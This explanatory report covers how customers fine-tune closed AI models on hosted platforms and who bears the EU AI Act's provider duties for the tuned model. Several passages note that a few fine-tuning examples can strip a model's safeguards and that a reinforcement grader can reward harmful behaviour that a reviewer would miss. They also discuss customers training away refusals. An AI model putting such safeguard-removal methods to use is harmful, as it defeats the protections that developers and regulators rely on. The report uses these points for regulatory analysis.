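# Obligations when customers fine-tune closed AI models on a hosted platform

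## How fine-tuning on a developer's platform works

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a fairly small set of examples so that it does a particular job in a particular way. A retailer might fine-tune a model to sort complaints under its own headings. Many of the models that businesses would like to adapt are closed, meaning that the company that trained them keeps the files and lets others use the model only through an online service. Some of these companies still sell fine-tuning. The customer sends training data, the company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer then uses the changed model over the internet without ever holding a copy.

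The host is often the original developer, which trained the base model, but it can also be a cloud company that runs the model by agreement with the developer. Either way, nobody knows the resulting model completely. The customer chose the training examples but cannot inspect the model's internals. The host can inspect them, but it did not choose the examples and may not know what the customer wants the model for. A law or contract that places duties on "the developer" has to apply to the customer, the host, or both, and determining which requires knowing who does what during fine-tuning.

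### Weights, adapters and methods

A language model consists of a very large number of numbers, called weights, arranged in tables (matrices). The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses its weights to calculate how probable each possible next token is. Training changes the weights so that the desired tokens become more probable. Fine-tuning continues this training on the customer's data, starting from an existing model called the base model.

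The host can do this in two ways, as Google Cloud explains for its Gemini models. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which costs more both in training and in later use. Adapter tuning leaves the base weights as they are and trains a small set of additional ones. In a common design, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), training produces two thin matrices B and A for a weight matrix W, and the model works with the sum

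W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 per cent as many. Google offers adapter sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and more time, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. This design lets a host keep a single copy of the base model and attach each customer's adapter to it. An adapter is of little use to anyone who lacks the base model, because it is a correction to that model's specific numbers.

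Customers choose between three training methods, which differ in what they have to supply. In supervised fine-tuning they supply prompts together with the answers they consider right, and training makes those answers more probable, token by token. The training file is plain text in a format called JSONL, with one complete example on each line. A line from the retailer's file could look like this:

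```
{"messages": [{"role": "user", "content": "Parcel two weeks late, box torn open."}, {"role": "assistant", "content": "late_delivery; damaged_packaging"}]}
```

OpenAI requires at least ten such lines in a file and sees improvements with 50 to 100, according to its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. Google recommends 100 to 500. The answer in a line can also be a function call. All ten lines of OpenAI's sample file pair a question about the weather in an American city with a call to a weather function, so that the model learns to use an outside program in the correct format. Supervised examples do not train the intermediate reasoning that many newer models write out before they answer. In December 2025, Google Cloud suggested turning that reasoning off or down to its lowest setting for tuned tasks.

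Preference tuning suits goals that are easier to recognise than to write down, such as a helpful tone. Each example contains one prompt and two responses, with a label for the better one. Training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred response and less likely to produce the other. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends a short round of supervised training on the preferred responses, then preference tuning of the resulting model. Microsoft and OpenAI offer a variant called direct preference optimisation, which trains directly on the pairs and, as Microsoft notes, needs no separate model to score the responses.

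Reinforcement fine-tuning does not require example answers. The customer supplies prompts (a few dozen can be enough) and a grader, which is a program or another AI model that scores the answers of the model being trained. The model produces several answers to a prompt, the grader scores each one, and the training step adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes this loop. Google's scores run from −1 to 1 and can combine up to 16 reward functions. A grader there may compare the answer with a reference text, ask a Gemini model to judge it against a rubric, run the customer's own Python code, or send the answer to a web address where the customer's software scores it. In April 2026, Microsoft added three GPT-4.1 models as graders (Microsoft, 2026).

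A reviewer checking a customer's supervised fine-tuning job can see the intended behaviour in the training file. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the prompts may be harmless while the grader rewards harmful behaviour, so a reviewer who reads only the prompts would miss the problem.

### One job, from upload to retirement

The customer first uploads a file of training data. At OpenAI, the file goes to the company's servers and the customer receives an identifier for it. At Google, the file goes into a storage bucket that the customer selects, and Google makes a transformed copy. Google stores this copy and the tuned model in the region where the job runs, but as of December 2025 it could move the computation to other regions in the US or the EU. The file must be in the right format, with a complete structure on every line. The host can also check the file for prohibited content before training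 (data screening).

Next the customer creates the job by naming a base model, a training file and a method. The customer can also adjust the number of epochs (complete passes through the data), a multiplier on the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) and, at Google, the adapter size. Google advises customers not to change these settings on a first run. None of the settings lets the customer see the base weights.

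Training takes minutes or hours. In the sample record in OpenAI's guide, a ten-epoch job ends about 15 minutes after it is created. Reinforcement fine-tuning costs are harder to predict, and Microsoft pauses a job once training and grading have cost $5,000, according to its *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. The customer can then deploy the latest checkpoint or resume the job with no further limit on cost.

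Checkpoints are copies of the model saved at different points in training. OpenAI saves one after each epoch, or full pass through the training file, and keeps the last three, because a model may improve for a few epochs and then begin to memorise the file. Each checkpoint is a working model that the customer can call, so an auditor may have to account for several models from a single job.

The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* said that, after training, OpenAI tests the model for safety in 13 categories of harm and blocks it from deployment if too many answers in a category fail. Google's tuning guide has an optional automatic evaluation, but the customer picks the criteria (the guide's example is fluency), so it is a check on quality.

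When fine-tuning finishes, the customer receives a name for the tuned model. OpenAI's names begin with "ft:", followed by the base model, the organisation and a short code. Google creates an endpoint, an address to which the customer's software sends its requests. Customers have some control over the model within the host's cloud. Microsoft lets them copy it to another region or subscription within the same corporate account, and Google has allowed them since October 2026 to protect tuned Gemini 3 models with their own encryption keys.

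When a customer uses a fine-tuned model, every prompt and answer passes through the host's machines. The host can therefore keep records and place a runtime filter (a separate classifier that checks prompts and answers) in front of the model. The customer can see less than the host. In October 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Google introduced an optional log that records the model, region, token counts, delay and error code for each request, but never the prompt or response. A customer that needs a record of what its model told someone would have to store the text itself. In November, Google added labels that let a reseller attach an anonymised user number to each request. Google can then trace a policy violation to one end user, and is less likely to take action against the reseller's whole project.

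A fine-tuned model normally lasts as long as the host keeps its base model running. In *Deprecations*, its list of retirements, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, among others. It recommends untuned base models as replacements. Affected customers still have their training files, but must fine-tune a different base model or do without fine-tuning.

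The division of control over the whole job is as follows.

| Item | Customer | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Picks one of the models on offer | Stores them; decides which models customers may tune, and until when |
| Adapter or tuned weights | Names, copies and uses the tuned model within the platform | Stores and runs it; releases no weights |
| Training data | Writes or collects it, and uploads it | Reads and converts it; can screen it and refuse the job |
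| Settings | Chooses method, epochs, learning-rate multiplier and any grader | Fixes the defaults and the permitted range |
| Test before use | Runs its own evaluations | Can set a pass mark and block the model |
| Logs | Stores its own prompts and answers; can switch on request records where the host offers them | Handles all traffic; can record and filter it |
| Switching off | Cancels the job or stops using the model | Can withdraw access, or retire the base model |

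### Three arrangements

The sequence above most closely fits self-serve fine-tuning on the original developer's own platform. OpenAI opened such a service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. By the following April, thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). At that volume, no one at the developer routinely reviews individual fine-tuning jobs, so any checking has to be largely automatic. One customer, the job site Indeed, tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain to job seekers why a vacancy might suit them. The tuned model needed 80 per cent fewer tokens in the prompt, and Indeed went from sending less than one million of these messages a month to roughly 20 million.

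A customer can also tune a closed model on another company's cloud. The main example is Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models for tuning on its Foundry platform. The host's column in the table covers both companies in this case. OpenAI trained the base model and knows how it was trained, while Microsoft takes in the customer's training file, runs the tuning job and serves the tuned model. The two companies also have different retirement schedules. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, told customers that from April 2026 Microsoft would be the only company still tuning those two models. A customer that relied on OpenAI's documentation for the retirement date of its model on Foundry could get the date wrong, and might well be wrong about which safety checks apply too.

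In the remaining arrangement, the developer's own staff build a model for one customer. OpenAI announced two grades of this service in April 2024. In one, assisted fine-tuning, its engineers help with data and evaluation and use settings unavailable on the self-serve platform. They worked this way with SK Telecom, a South Korean operator with more than 30 million subscribers, to adapt GPT-4 to customer service in Korean. OpenAI reported that after a few weeks' work, conversation summaries had improved by 35 per cent and recognition of what the caller wanted by 33 per cent.

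A custom-trained model goes further. For Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, OpenAI added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of material on case law and altered every step of the training process. It reported 83 per cent more factual responses and said that lawyers preferred the new model's output to GPT-4's 97 per cent of the time. These are OpenAI's own figures, and it did not identify the test set in its announcement. OpenAI's role in the project matters more than these results for allocating duties. Its staff saw the data, knew the purpose and designed the training, so OpenAI could hardly claim not to know what Harvey was doing.

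With hosted fine-tuning, the developer can inspect the training file, filter the model's answers and revoke access, though it may choose not to. If a customer instead downloads a model with open weights and trains it on their own computers, the developer has no way to see the data or take the model back.

### What is on offer, with dates

Offers change within months, so each entry below holds only for the date beside it.

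| Company | Closed models that customers can tune | Date and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano (supervised) | June 2026; existing customers only. Nano due to shut down on 23 October 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini | February 2026; GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers only after March |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 (reinforcement) | May 2026; restricted access |
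| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash (supervised) | 19 October 2026; generally available |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash (supervised) | 20 November 2026; generally available |

OpenAI began closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from 6 January 2027. If the October shutdowns went ahead as planned, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini remain available for supervised fine-tuning.

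Microsoft promised to let customers fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until at least the end of September 2026, and to keep the tuned models running until 31 March 2027. For the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, fine-tuning ends when the base model retires, and customers can use their tuned models for another year after that. Microsoft announced fine-tuning for GPT-5 on 30 May 2026. It is in "gated" general availability, which suggests that customers need approval.

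Of the three, only Google is clearly adding tunable models, and it also supports preference tuning and reinforcement fine-tuning for some Gemini models. But it launched its more capable Gemini 4 models in October and November 2026 without listing fine-tuning as a feature. OpenAI's tunable models are even older. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and by mid-2026 OpenAI was directing users of its older models to the GPT-5.6 family.

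Amazon, through its Bedrock cloud service, and the French developer Mistral have also sold hosted fine-tuning. The closed models that each company lets customers tune in November 2026 are unconfirmed. A model list from 2024 or 2025 is poor evidence, because the lists at OpenAI and Google have changed quickly. Customers should check the company's current documentation and keep a dated copy.

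## Deciding who is the provider of the fine-tuned model under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose AI models on the provider. Hosted fine-tuning makes the provider harder to identify because the customer chooses the data and the purpose, while the host runs the training and keeps the weights. In an ordinary fine-tuning job, the customer almost certainly does not become the provider of the model, although it may be the provider of the product it builds. The provider is less clear for very large jobs, models built to order and models tuned on a third company's cloud. It is also unsettled how far the original developer is responsible for a version that a customer has fine-tuned.

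### The definition in the Act

Under Article 3(3), the provider of a general-purpose AI model is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business. Under recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a developer can do this through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a closed model. According to the same recital, companies may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". The Act does not specify how much modification creates a new model, or who then becomes the provider.

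Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly. Some earlier readings were much broader. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) took recital 109 to mean that anyone who fine-tunes a model takes on provider obligations for the changes. *How the EU’s rules on AI models will ripple down*, an article from the regulatory news service MLex, raised the possibility of all provider obligations, including those on copyright, falling on any company that altered a model.

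The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, and it has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Paragraph numbers below follow the text of 18 July 2025, whose cross-references are unreliable. For example, paragraph 67 refers to paragraph 60 for a threshold that is in paragraph 63. The Commission reportedly issued a later version, C(2025) 7719, on 19 November 2025, so anyone who cites a paragraph or footnote in a contract should check its wording and number there.

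The question of who the provider is arises only if the tuned model is still general-purpose, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's examples of models that are not general-purpose include ones that can only transcribe speech or play chess, however much compute their training took. A model that a retailer has tuned to sort complaints can probably still draft letters and write code if the base model could. A customer that wants to argue that its tuned model is no longer general-purpose needs test results showing that the model has lost such abilities.

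Someone must also have placed the model on the market. In the Commission's view, internal use can count if the process the model is used for is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that used a tuned model only in its back office, to assess loan applications, would therefore not be exempt just because the use was internal.

The Act also separates models from AI systems, so one product can have two providers with different duties. A system is a model plus whatever makes it usable, such as a chat window. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that a company that builds a chatbot on a general-purpose model and sells it under its own brand is the system's provider, while the company that supplied the model remains the model's provider.

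### Who modifies the model when the host runs the job

Who counts as the provider depends largely on who modifies the model. In paragraph 23, the Commission treats a model's life as starting with the large pre-training run, meaning the foundational training on a large amount of data. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf is part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. A developer that fine-tunes its own model for its own purposes therefore does not create a new model. Paragraph 60 defines a downstream modifier as an actor that changes the model, is distinct from the original provider and does not act on its behalf.

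Hosted fine-tuning does not fit either paragraph neatly, because the customer orders the change and the host carries it out. In footnote 12, the Commission says that whether the original provider or a downstream actor has modified the model depends on a case-by-case assessment, and that an important factor "may be who has the control over the model's weights". It gives fine-tuning via API as an example. The wording is cautious, since control is only one factor and only "may be" important, but this is the only sentence in the guidelines' section on downstream modifiers about fine-tuning through a service.

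Under one reading (the control reading), whoever controls the weights is the modifier. The host controls them during the fine-tuning job and afterwards. On the original developer's own platform, the developer is therefore the modifier, and the tuned version is a stage in the lifecycle of the developer's own model. The wording of paragraph 23 supports this reading because it covers development "performed by the provider", and the developer performs the training even though a customer ordered it. The developer would remain the provider whatever the size of the job, even if a customer ordered a run half as large as the original training.

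On the purpose reading, whoever chooses the data and purpose is the modifier. The customer is then the modifier, and the host is its contractor. Article 3(3) supports this, since a company that has a model developed by someone else can be its provider. In the Commission's example in paragraph 51, actor B develops a model on behalf of actor A, A places it on the market, and A is the provider. By the same logic, a company that has a model modified for it is the modifier. The customer is hardly acting on the developer's behalf, since it is paying the developer for a service. Whether the customer becomes a provider depends on how much it has changed the model, which the Commission measures mainly by compute.

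For small fine-tuning jobs, neither reading makes the customer a provider, but the two differ on the developer's duties. Under the control reading, the tuned version is the developer's model, so the developer's duties clearly extend to it. Under the purpose reading, the customer has modified the model too little to become a provider, and the Commission does not specify who is responsible for the modified version. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) concludes that responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider, even for changes it did not make.

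Paragraph 65 helps test both readings. There the Commission explains that a very large modification should shift duties to the modifier because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk". This suggests that the original provider can foresee the change from a small modification and should allow for it in its own risk assessment. The Commission does not say this explicitly, but the inference is reasonable for hosted fine-tuning. A developer that sells the service knows that customers will tune the model, and researchers have published what can go wrong. Stanford HAI (2024) describes a case in which ten training examples costing under $0.20 compromised the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

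The two readings give different results for large fine-tuning jobs. Under the purpose reading, a customer that crosses the compute threshold becomes responsible for its change, as paragraph 65 suggests it should. Under the control reading, the developer stays responsible, even though the Commission considers this kind of change unforeseeable. The control reading could be defended on the grounds that a host does not need to foresee the change, because it can read the training file before the job and test the model afterwards, and that the Commission was thinking of modifiers who work out of the developer's sight. This defence is fair where the developer is the host and actually tests the result. It is much weaker if the customer brings trillions of tokens of its own data, because nobody at the host will read them.

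The meaning of "control" is also unclear. A customer that encrypts its tuned model with its own key, as Google allows for Gemini 3 models, may be able to stop the host from using the weights but still cannot read or export them. Footnote 12 does not address this division of control. It is still the most specific guidance available for self-serve jobs of ordinary size, and it supports treating the original developer as the modifier. Paragraph 65 makes the purpose reading more convincing for very large jobs.

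### The one-third test

A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (paragraph 62). The Commission uses training compute as an indicator, and expects a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute (paragraph 63). The threshold is relative because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same amount of data, so modifiers of large models would reach a fixed threshold with much less data.

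Take a hypothetical model with 200 billion active parameters, the weights that take part in processing each token. A customer supplies 10 million tokens and the host runs through them three times, so the model trains on 30 million tokens in total. A common estimate allows six operations per parameter per token: two to process the token and four to work out the correction to the weights. The job therefore uses

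6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^7) = 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

The customer would next need a third of the original model's training compute, but it usually cannot find the training compute of a closed model. The developer may not have disclosed it, and the customer cannot estimate it if it knows neither the model's size nor the amount of training data. For such cases, the Commission provides fallback thresholds in paragraph 64. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) otherwise. The job in the example uses about 93,000 times less compute than the higher threshold and about 930 times less than the lower one. To reach the higher threshold, the host would have to run through the customer's file about 278,000 times.

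A customer that does not know the model's size cannot calculate its own job's compute either, but it can calculate how large the model would have to be for the job to reach the threshold that applies to models with systemic risk. With 30 million training tokens, the model would need more than 18 quadrillion active parameters, far more than any known model has. The customer knows the number of tokens and passes, which is enough to show that an ordinary job falls well short of the threshold.

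In most cases, customers can also safely rely on the fallback, because anyone below it is below the true threshold too. The Act presumes systemic risk in a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a third of that model's true compute must be higher than the fallback. The exception is a model that the Commission has designated as having systemic risk despite being trained with less compute.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, so the length of the customer's file is a poor guide to the compute used. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities that count as training compute when the Commission applies the 10^25 threshold. A cautious customer would ask the host for a figure that includes the generated answers. The Commission does not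 specify whether successive modifications by one customer add up, and Orrick advises customers to keep a running total. In the example, the customer would need about 93,000 jobs, each building on the last, to reach the threshold.

The control reading also creates a problem for adding up compute. If every tuned version is the original model, the compute of all customers' jobs would seem to count towards that model's total, which paragraph 31 requires some developers to monitor throughout its life. Three hundred thousand jobs of the example's size would total about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a presumption of systemic risk, even though no single version would have had all that training. It makes more sense to count each version separately, but that means treating the versions as different models for at least this purpose.

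The Commission has not been consistent about how firm the one-third threshold is. In its guidelines, the threshold is an "indicative criterion" for a significant change, so a much smaller fine-tuning job could in principle make the customer a provider if it greatly increased systemic risk. In its FAQ on the guidelines, the Commission writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and ties those circumstances specifically to the threshold. The FAQ supports an ordinary customer's position that it is not a provider. But a customer that deliberately trains away a highly capable model's refusals would be unwise to rely on the FAQ, since neither text binds a court and the guidelines leave room for the opposite answer.

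A customer that becomes a provider by fine-tuning a model has the basic provider duties only for its modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the customer must also meet the duties for models with systemic risk, including notifying the Commission.

### Four arrangements

The table applies both readings to the arrangements that a customer is likely to meet.

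| Arrangement | If control of the weights decides | If data and purpose decide | Likely provider of the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-serve job on the developer's platform | Developer | Customer is the modifier, but far below the line | Developer |
| Custom model built by the developer's staff | Developer | Customer may be the modifier, usually below the line | Developer, unless the customer markets the model as its own |
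| Closed model tuned on another company's cloud | Depends on whether the cloud company acts for the developer | Customer is the modifier, but far below the line | Developer |
| Large continued training from an intermediate checkpoint | Developer, if it keeps the weights | Customer, if the run exceeds the line | Customer above the line; developer below it |

Whether a self-serve customer is the provider of the fine-tuned model may depend on what it sells. In a scenario from CMS, a company that modestly tunes a general-purpose model and offers a chatbot under its own brand remains only the provider of an AI system. Orrick sees an exception to the usual rule if the customer places the modified model itself on the market under its own name or trademark. It bases this on the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. The two firms have different products in mind. A retailer that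 uses a tuned model on its customer-service page is offering a service that contains a model. A software company that resells access to the tuned model under a new name, so that others can build on it, looks much more like the provider described in Article 3(3), even after very little fine-tuning. Such a company should settle with the developer before launch whether it is the provider.

OpenAI's project for the legal software company Harvey illustrates how the test would apply to a custom model today. The developer controls the weights and performs the training, so paragraph 23 suggests that the developer is the provider. The customer commissioned the model, so paragraph 51 could suggest that the customer is the provider if the customer markets the model as its own. However, the example in paragraph 51 concerns a whole model developed for someone else, while a custom project starts from the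 developer's existing model.

Compute is unlikely to change who counts as the provider. If the base model had the 200 billion active parameters of the earlier example, one pass through Harvey's 10 billion tokens of case law would take 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/280 of the threshold for a model with systemic risk. The developer could also foresee the change, since its own engineers designed it.

Three companies are involved when a model is tuned on another company's cloud: the developer, the cloud company and the customer. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded in November 2025 that customers could tune Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller Anthropic model, through Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft similarly offers OpenAI's models for tuning. The cloud company runs the machines that hold the weights, but whether it controls the weights for the developer or for itself depends on an agreement that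 the customer will probably never see.

If the cloud company acts for the developer, the tuned version counts as part of the developer's model under paragraph 23. If the cloud company acts for itself, it is a downstream actor, and an ordinary fine-tuning job is too small to make it a provider. Storing the model does not make it a provider either. In the Commission's closest example, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's online repository remains the provider. The remaining candidate is the original developer, which may know less about the tuned version than the cloud company or the customer, because the customer's file goes to the cloud company.

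If a developer first supplies its model outside the EU and clearly excludes use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU becomes the provider of the model (paragraph 59). This applies however much the company fine-tuned the model, and even if it did no fine-tuning. A customer using a foreign cloud region should check that the developer permits use of the model in the EU.

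A customer is most likely to become a provider through large continued training. The customer takes an intermediate checkpoint, saved partway through the model's original training, and trains it further on a mixture that includes its own data. Amazon's Nova Forge appears to offer this, though how it divides control of the weights and how much compute its customers use are unconfirmed. With a model of 200 billion active parameters, a customer would need about 2.8 trillion training tokens to reach the fallback threshold. A company with a large archive and budget might do that, but a typical business customer would not.

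When a customer starts from a checkpoint saved partway through training, it is also unclear whether the one-third threshold is based on the compute used for the finished model or for the checkpoint. Suppose the finished model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the checkpoint had used 1.2 × 10^25. A third of the finished model's compute is 10^25, while a third of the checkpoint's is 4 × 10^24, so a fine-tuning run of 6 × 10^24 would exceed only the checkpoint-based threshold. The Commission does not address this directly, but in paragraph 23 it treats the stages of a model's development as one model, which favours using the finished model's total. A customer that does not know that total has to use the fallback threshold, which a run of 6 × 10^24 would exceed.

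The customer should make this calculation before training starts. The Commission expects developers to estimate compute in advance, and a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the systemic-risk requirement. If the customer's run will exceed the threshold, it would be risky to rely on footnote 12 and assume that the developer remains the provider simply because it keeps the weights.

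### Arguments for and against the approach

The main argument for a high threshold is the number of companies that would otherwise become providers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows modifications, grew from more than 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023. Regulating every company that modifies a model would stretch the regulator's resources. It would also fall hardest on small firms, some of which would leave the market or ignore the rules. A high threshold would also avoid giving customers duties they cannot carry out, which would protect nobody. The paper adds that a company with only API access to the model, as in hosted fine-tuning, may not notice that it has weakened the safeguards and may be unable to repair them if it does.

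Critics can reply that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. Williams and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others, who expressed the benefit of various improvements as the extra training compute that would have produced the same gain. Most of the techniques they examined were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the relevant benchmark, and many were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. A modification can therefore make a model considerably more capable, and so be significant in the sense of paragraph 62, while using far less than a third of the model's original training compute. However, some of these techniques change how people prompt a model or connect it to tools, so the figures do not show that every small fine-tuning job has such an effect.

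The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy but says companies can estimate it fairly easily. It also describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking, since few modifications meet it now, and says it may change its approach. This is a reasonable defence of using a compute threshold to sort thousands of routine fine-tuning jobs. It does not address the concern that a job using little compute can remove important safeguards, because such a job will still need little compute even if other modifications use more.

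Orrick's main objection is that a customer whose modification falls below the threshold has no duty under the Act to tell the original provider about it. The original provider may then have to keep its documentation up to date without knowing what changed, and perhaps nobody will record any new biases or risks in the tuned model. This problem is less serious for hosted fine-tuning than for downloadable models, because the host has the training file and a record of the job. A developer that hosts its own model therefore already has this information. If another company hosts the model, the developer gets it only if that company or the customer passes it on.

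*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the guidelines never clearly define an AI model, which leaves doubt about what counts as modifying one. For example, a base model with an adapter attached could be described as a modified model or as the original model with an added component. The Commission treats fine-tuning as a form of modification, so it would probably call this a modified model, but it has not explained where a model ends and a component begins.

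Placing duties on the original developer has drawbacks too. Williams and colleagues warn that the regulator may have no direct power over a customer that makes a dangerous change. Developers might also respond by banning modifications or by storing customers' conversations for long periods. Williams and colleagues also mention a loophole in which a developer barred from training on certain data could set up a subsidiary to do it. In the EU, paragraph 23 partly closes that loophole, because work done on the provider's behalf counts as the provider's own. The other drawbacks remain, although with hosted fine-tuning the developer can at least withdraw a dangerous model.

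Williams and colleagues favour regulating original developers first and adding duties for a limited group of modifiers if harm from modified models makes that necessary. Under the test they sketch, the original model must already fall under the rules. The modifier must also either have intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards, or have other reasons to believe that the change could create unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer, a large gain in capability in a high-risk field, or the use of substantial compute. A modifier that met the test would register with the authority and show that its version was acceptably safe. Williams and colleagues concede that the broader criteria would leave modifiers to judge their own risk. They also concede that some modifiers could not measure their compute accurately, and suggest the amount of fine-tuning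 data as a possible substitute.

Under their test, a retailer whose complaint sorter had become slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests, without the retailer's knowledge, would normally have no new duties. But a customer on the same platform that trained the same model on a few hundred examples to remove its refusals would have to register and justify the result, even though both jobs used negligible compute. Neither customer would be a provider under the Commission's one-third compute threshold. To treat the second customer as a provider, the Commission would have to set aside this indicative threshold and show directly that the fine-tuning had significantly changed the model's systemic risk.

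## Carrying out the EU duties of developer and customer

After an ordinary fine-tuning job, the original developer is still the provider of the general-purpose model. The customer is the provider of an AI system that contains the model, or a deployer, meaning a company that uses an AI system in its own work. The developer's duties come mainly from Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, and the customer's from Article 50. Both must also observe a new ban on certain sexual imagery. The duties start on different dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set some of these dates.

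| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55, for models placed on the market from that date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those articles; Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | The imagery ban; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Articles 53 and 55, for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
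| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

### What the developer prepares before release

Under Article 53, every provider of a closed general-purpose model needs technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before placing the model on the market.

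The technical documentation covers how the developer trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. National authorities can ask for it, and so can the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. A separate set of documents is for companies that build on the model, and a customer that tunes a model for its own product is entitled to it. According to the Commission, the developer must keep both sets up to date throughout the model's life.

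Fine-tuning can make these documents misleading for customers. A developer might report that its base model refuses 98 per cent of dangerous requests, but a retailer's tuned version may refuse fewer. The Commission does not explain whether the developer has to document the lower rate. The developer must do so if it counts as the modifier of the tuned version, but if the customer counts as the modifier, the developer need only document the base model. Even then, the documents are meant to give customers a good understanding of the model they are building on, and the developer knows that some customers will tune it.

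It would be more useful for the developer to add a section on fine-tuning to the model's documentation than to write a separate file for every tuned version, which would help hardly anyone. In that section, the developer could describe the available methods and the tests that the host runs on tuned models, report how much safety results changed in its own trial jobs, and list what customers should retest.

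When a cloud company hosts the model, someone has to make sure the developer's documents reach the customer. A customer that cannot get them can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2), as an article on Mondaq points out. The office has also opened a reporting channel for such companies, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

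The copyright policy must set out how the developer complies with EU copyright law, including how it identifies and respects rightsholders' refusals to let others mine their works for data. One policy can cover all of a developer's models, but the developer has to apply it throughout each model's life. If a tuned version counts as part of the original model's life, the policy also covers the files customers upload for tuning. A host can scan a file of 10,000 news articles for prohibited content, but it cannot tell from the text whether the customer had permission to use them. The policy can realistically require customers to hold the necessary rights, and it can explain what the host will do if a rightsholder complains.

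### Customer data in the public training summary

The summary is the only one of the four documents that every provider must publish. Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025). In it, they give the amount of training data in very broad ranges, describe where the data came from, and explain how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. They must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the market, on their own website and on every public channel that distributes the model, which would include Microsoft's platform for an OpenAI model offered there.

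The Commission's notice and template don't make clear whether customers' training files belong in the summary. The general rule, in paragraph 13 of the notice, is that the summary covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning. But section 2.4 of the template, on user data, excludes "customer data to fine-tune models for specific purposes". Read strictly, this only keeps the data out of section 2.4, though a developer could easily take it for a general exemption. Private datasets from third parties belong in section 2.2.2 and anything not covered elsewhere belongs in section 2.6, and neither section repeats the exclusion.

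The better reading is that a developer can leave customers' files out of the base model's summary. A file that trained only one customer's adapter did not train the base model, so listing it in the summary would mislead readers. It could also reveal a customer's business, and the Commission designed the template with trade secrets in mind. The exclusion in section 2.4 would achieve little if the developer had to report the same data two sections later.

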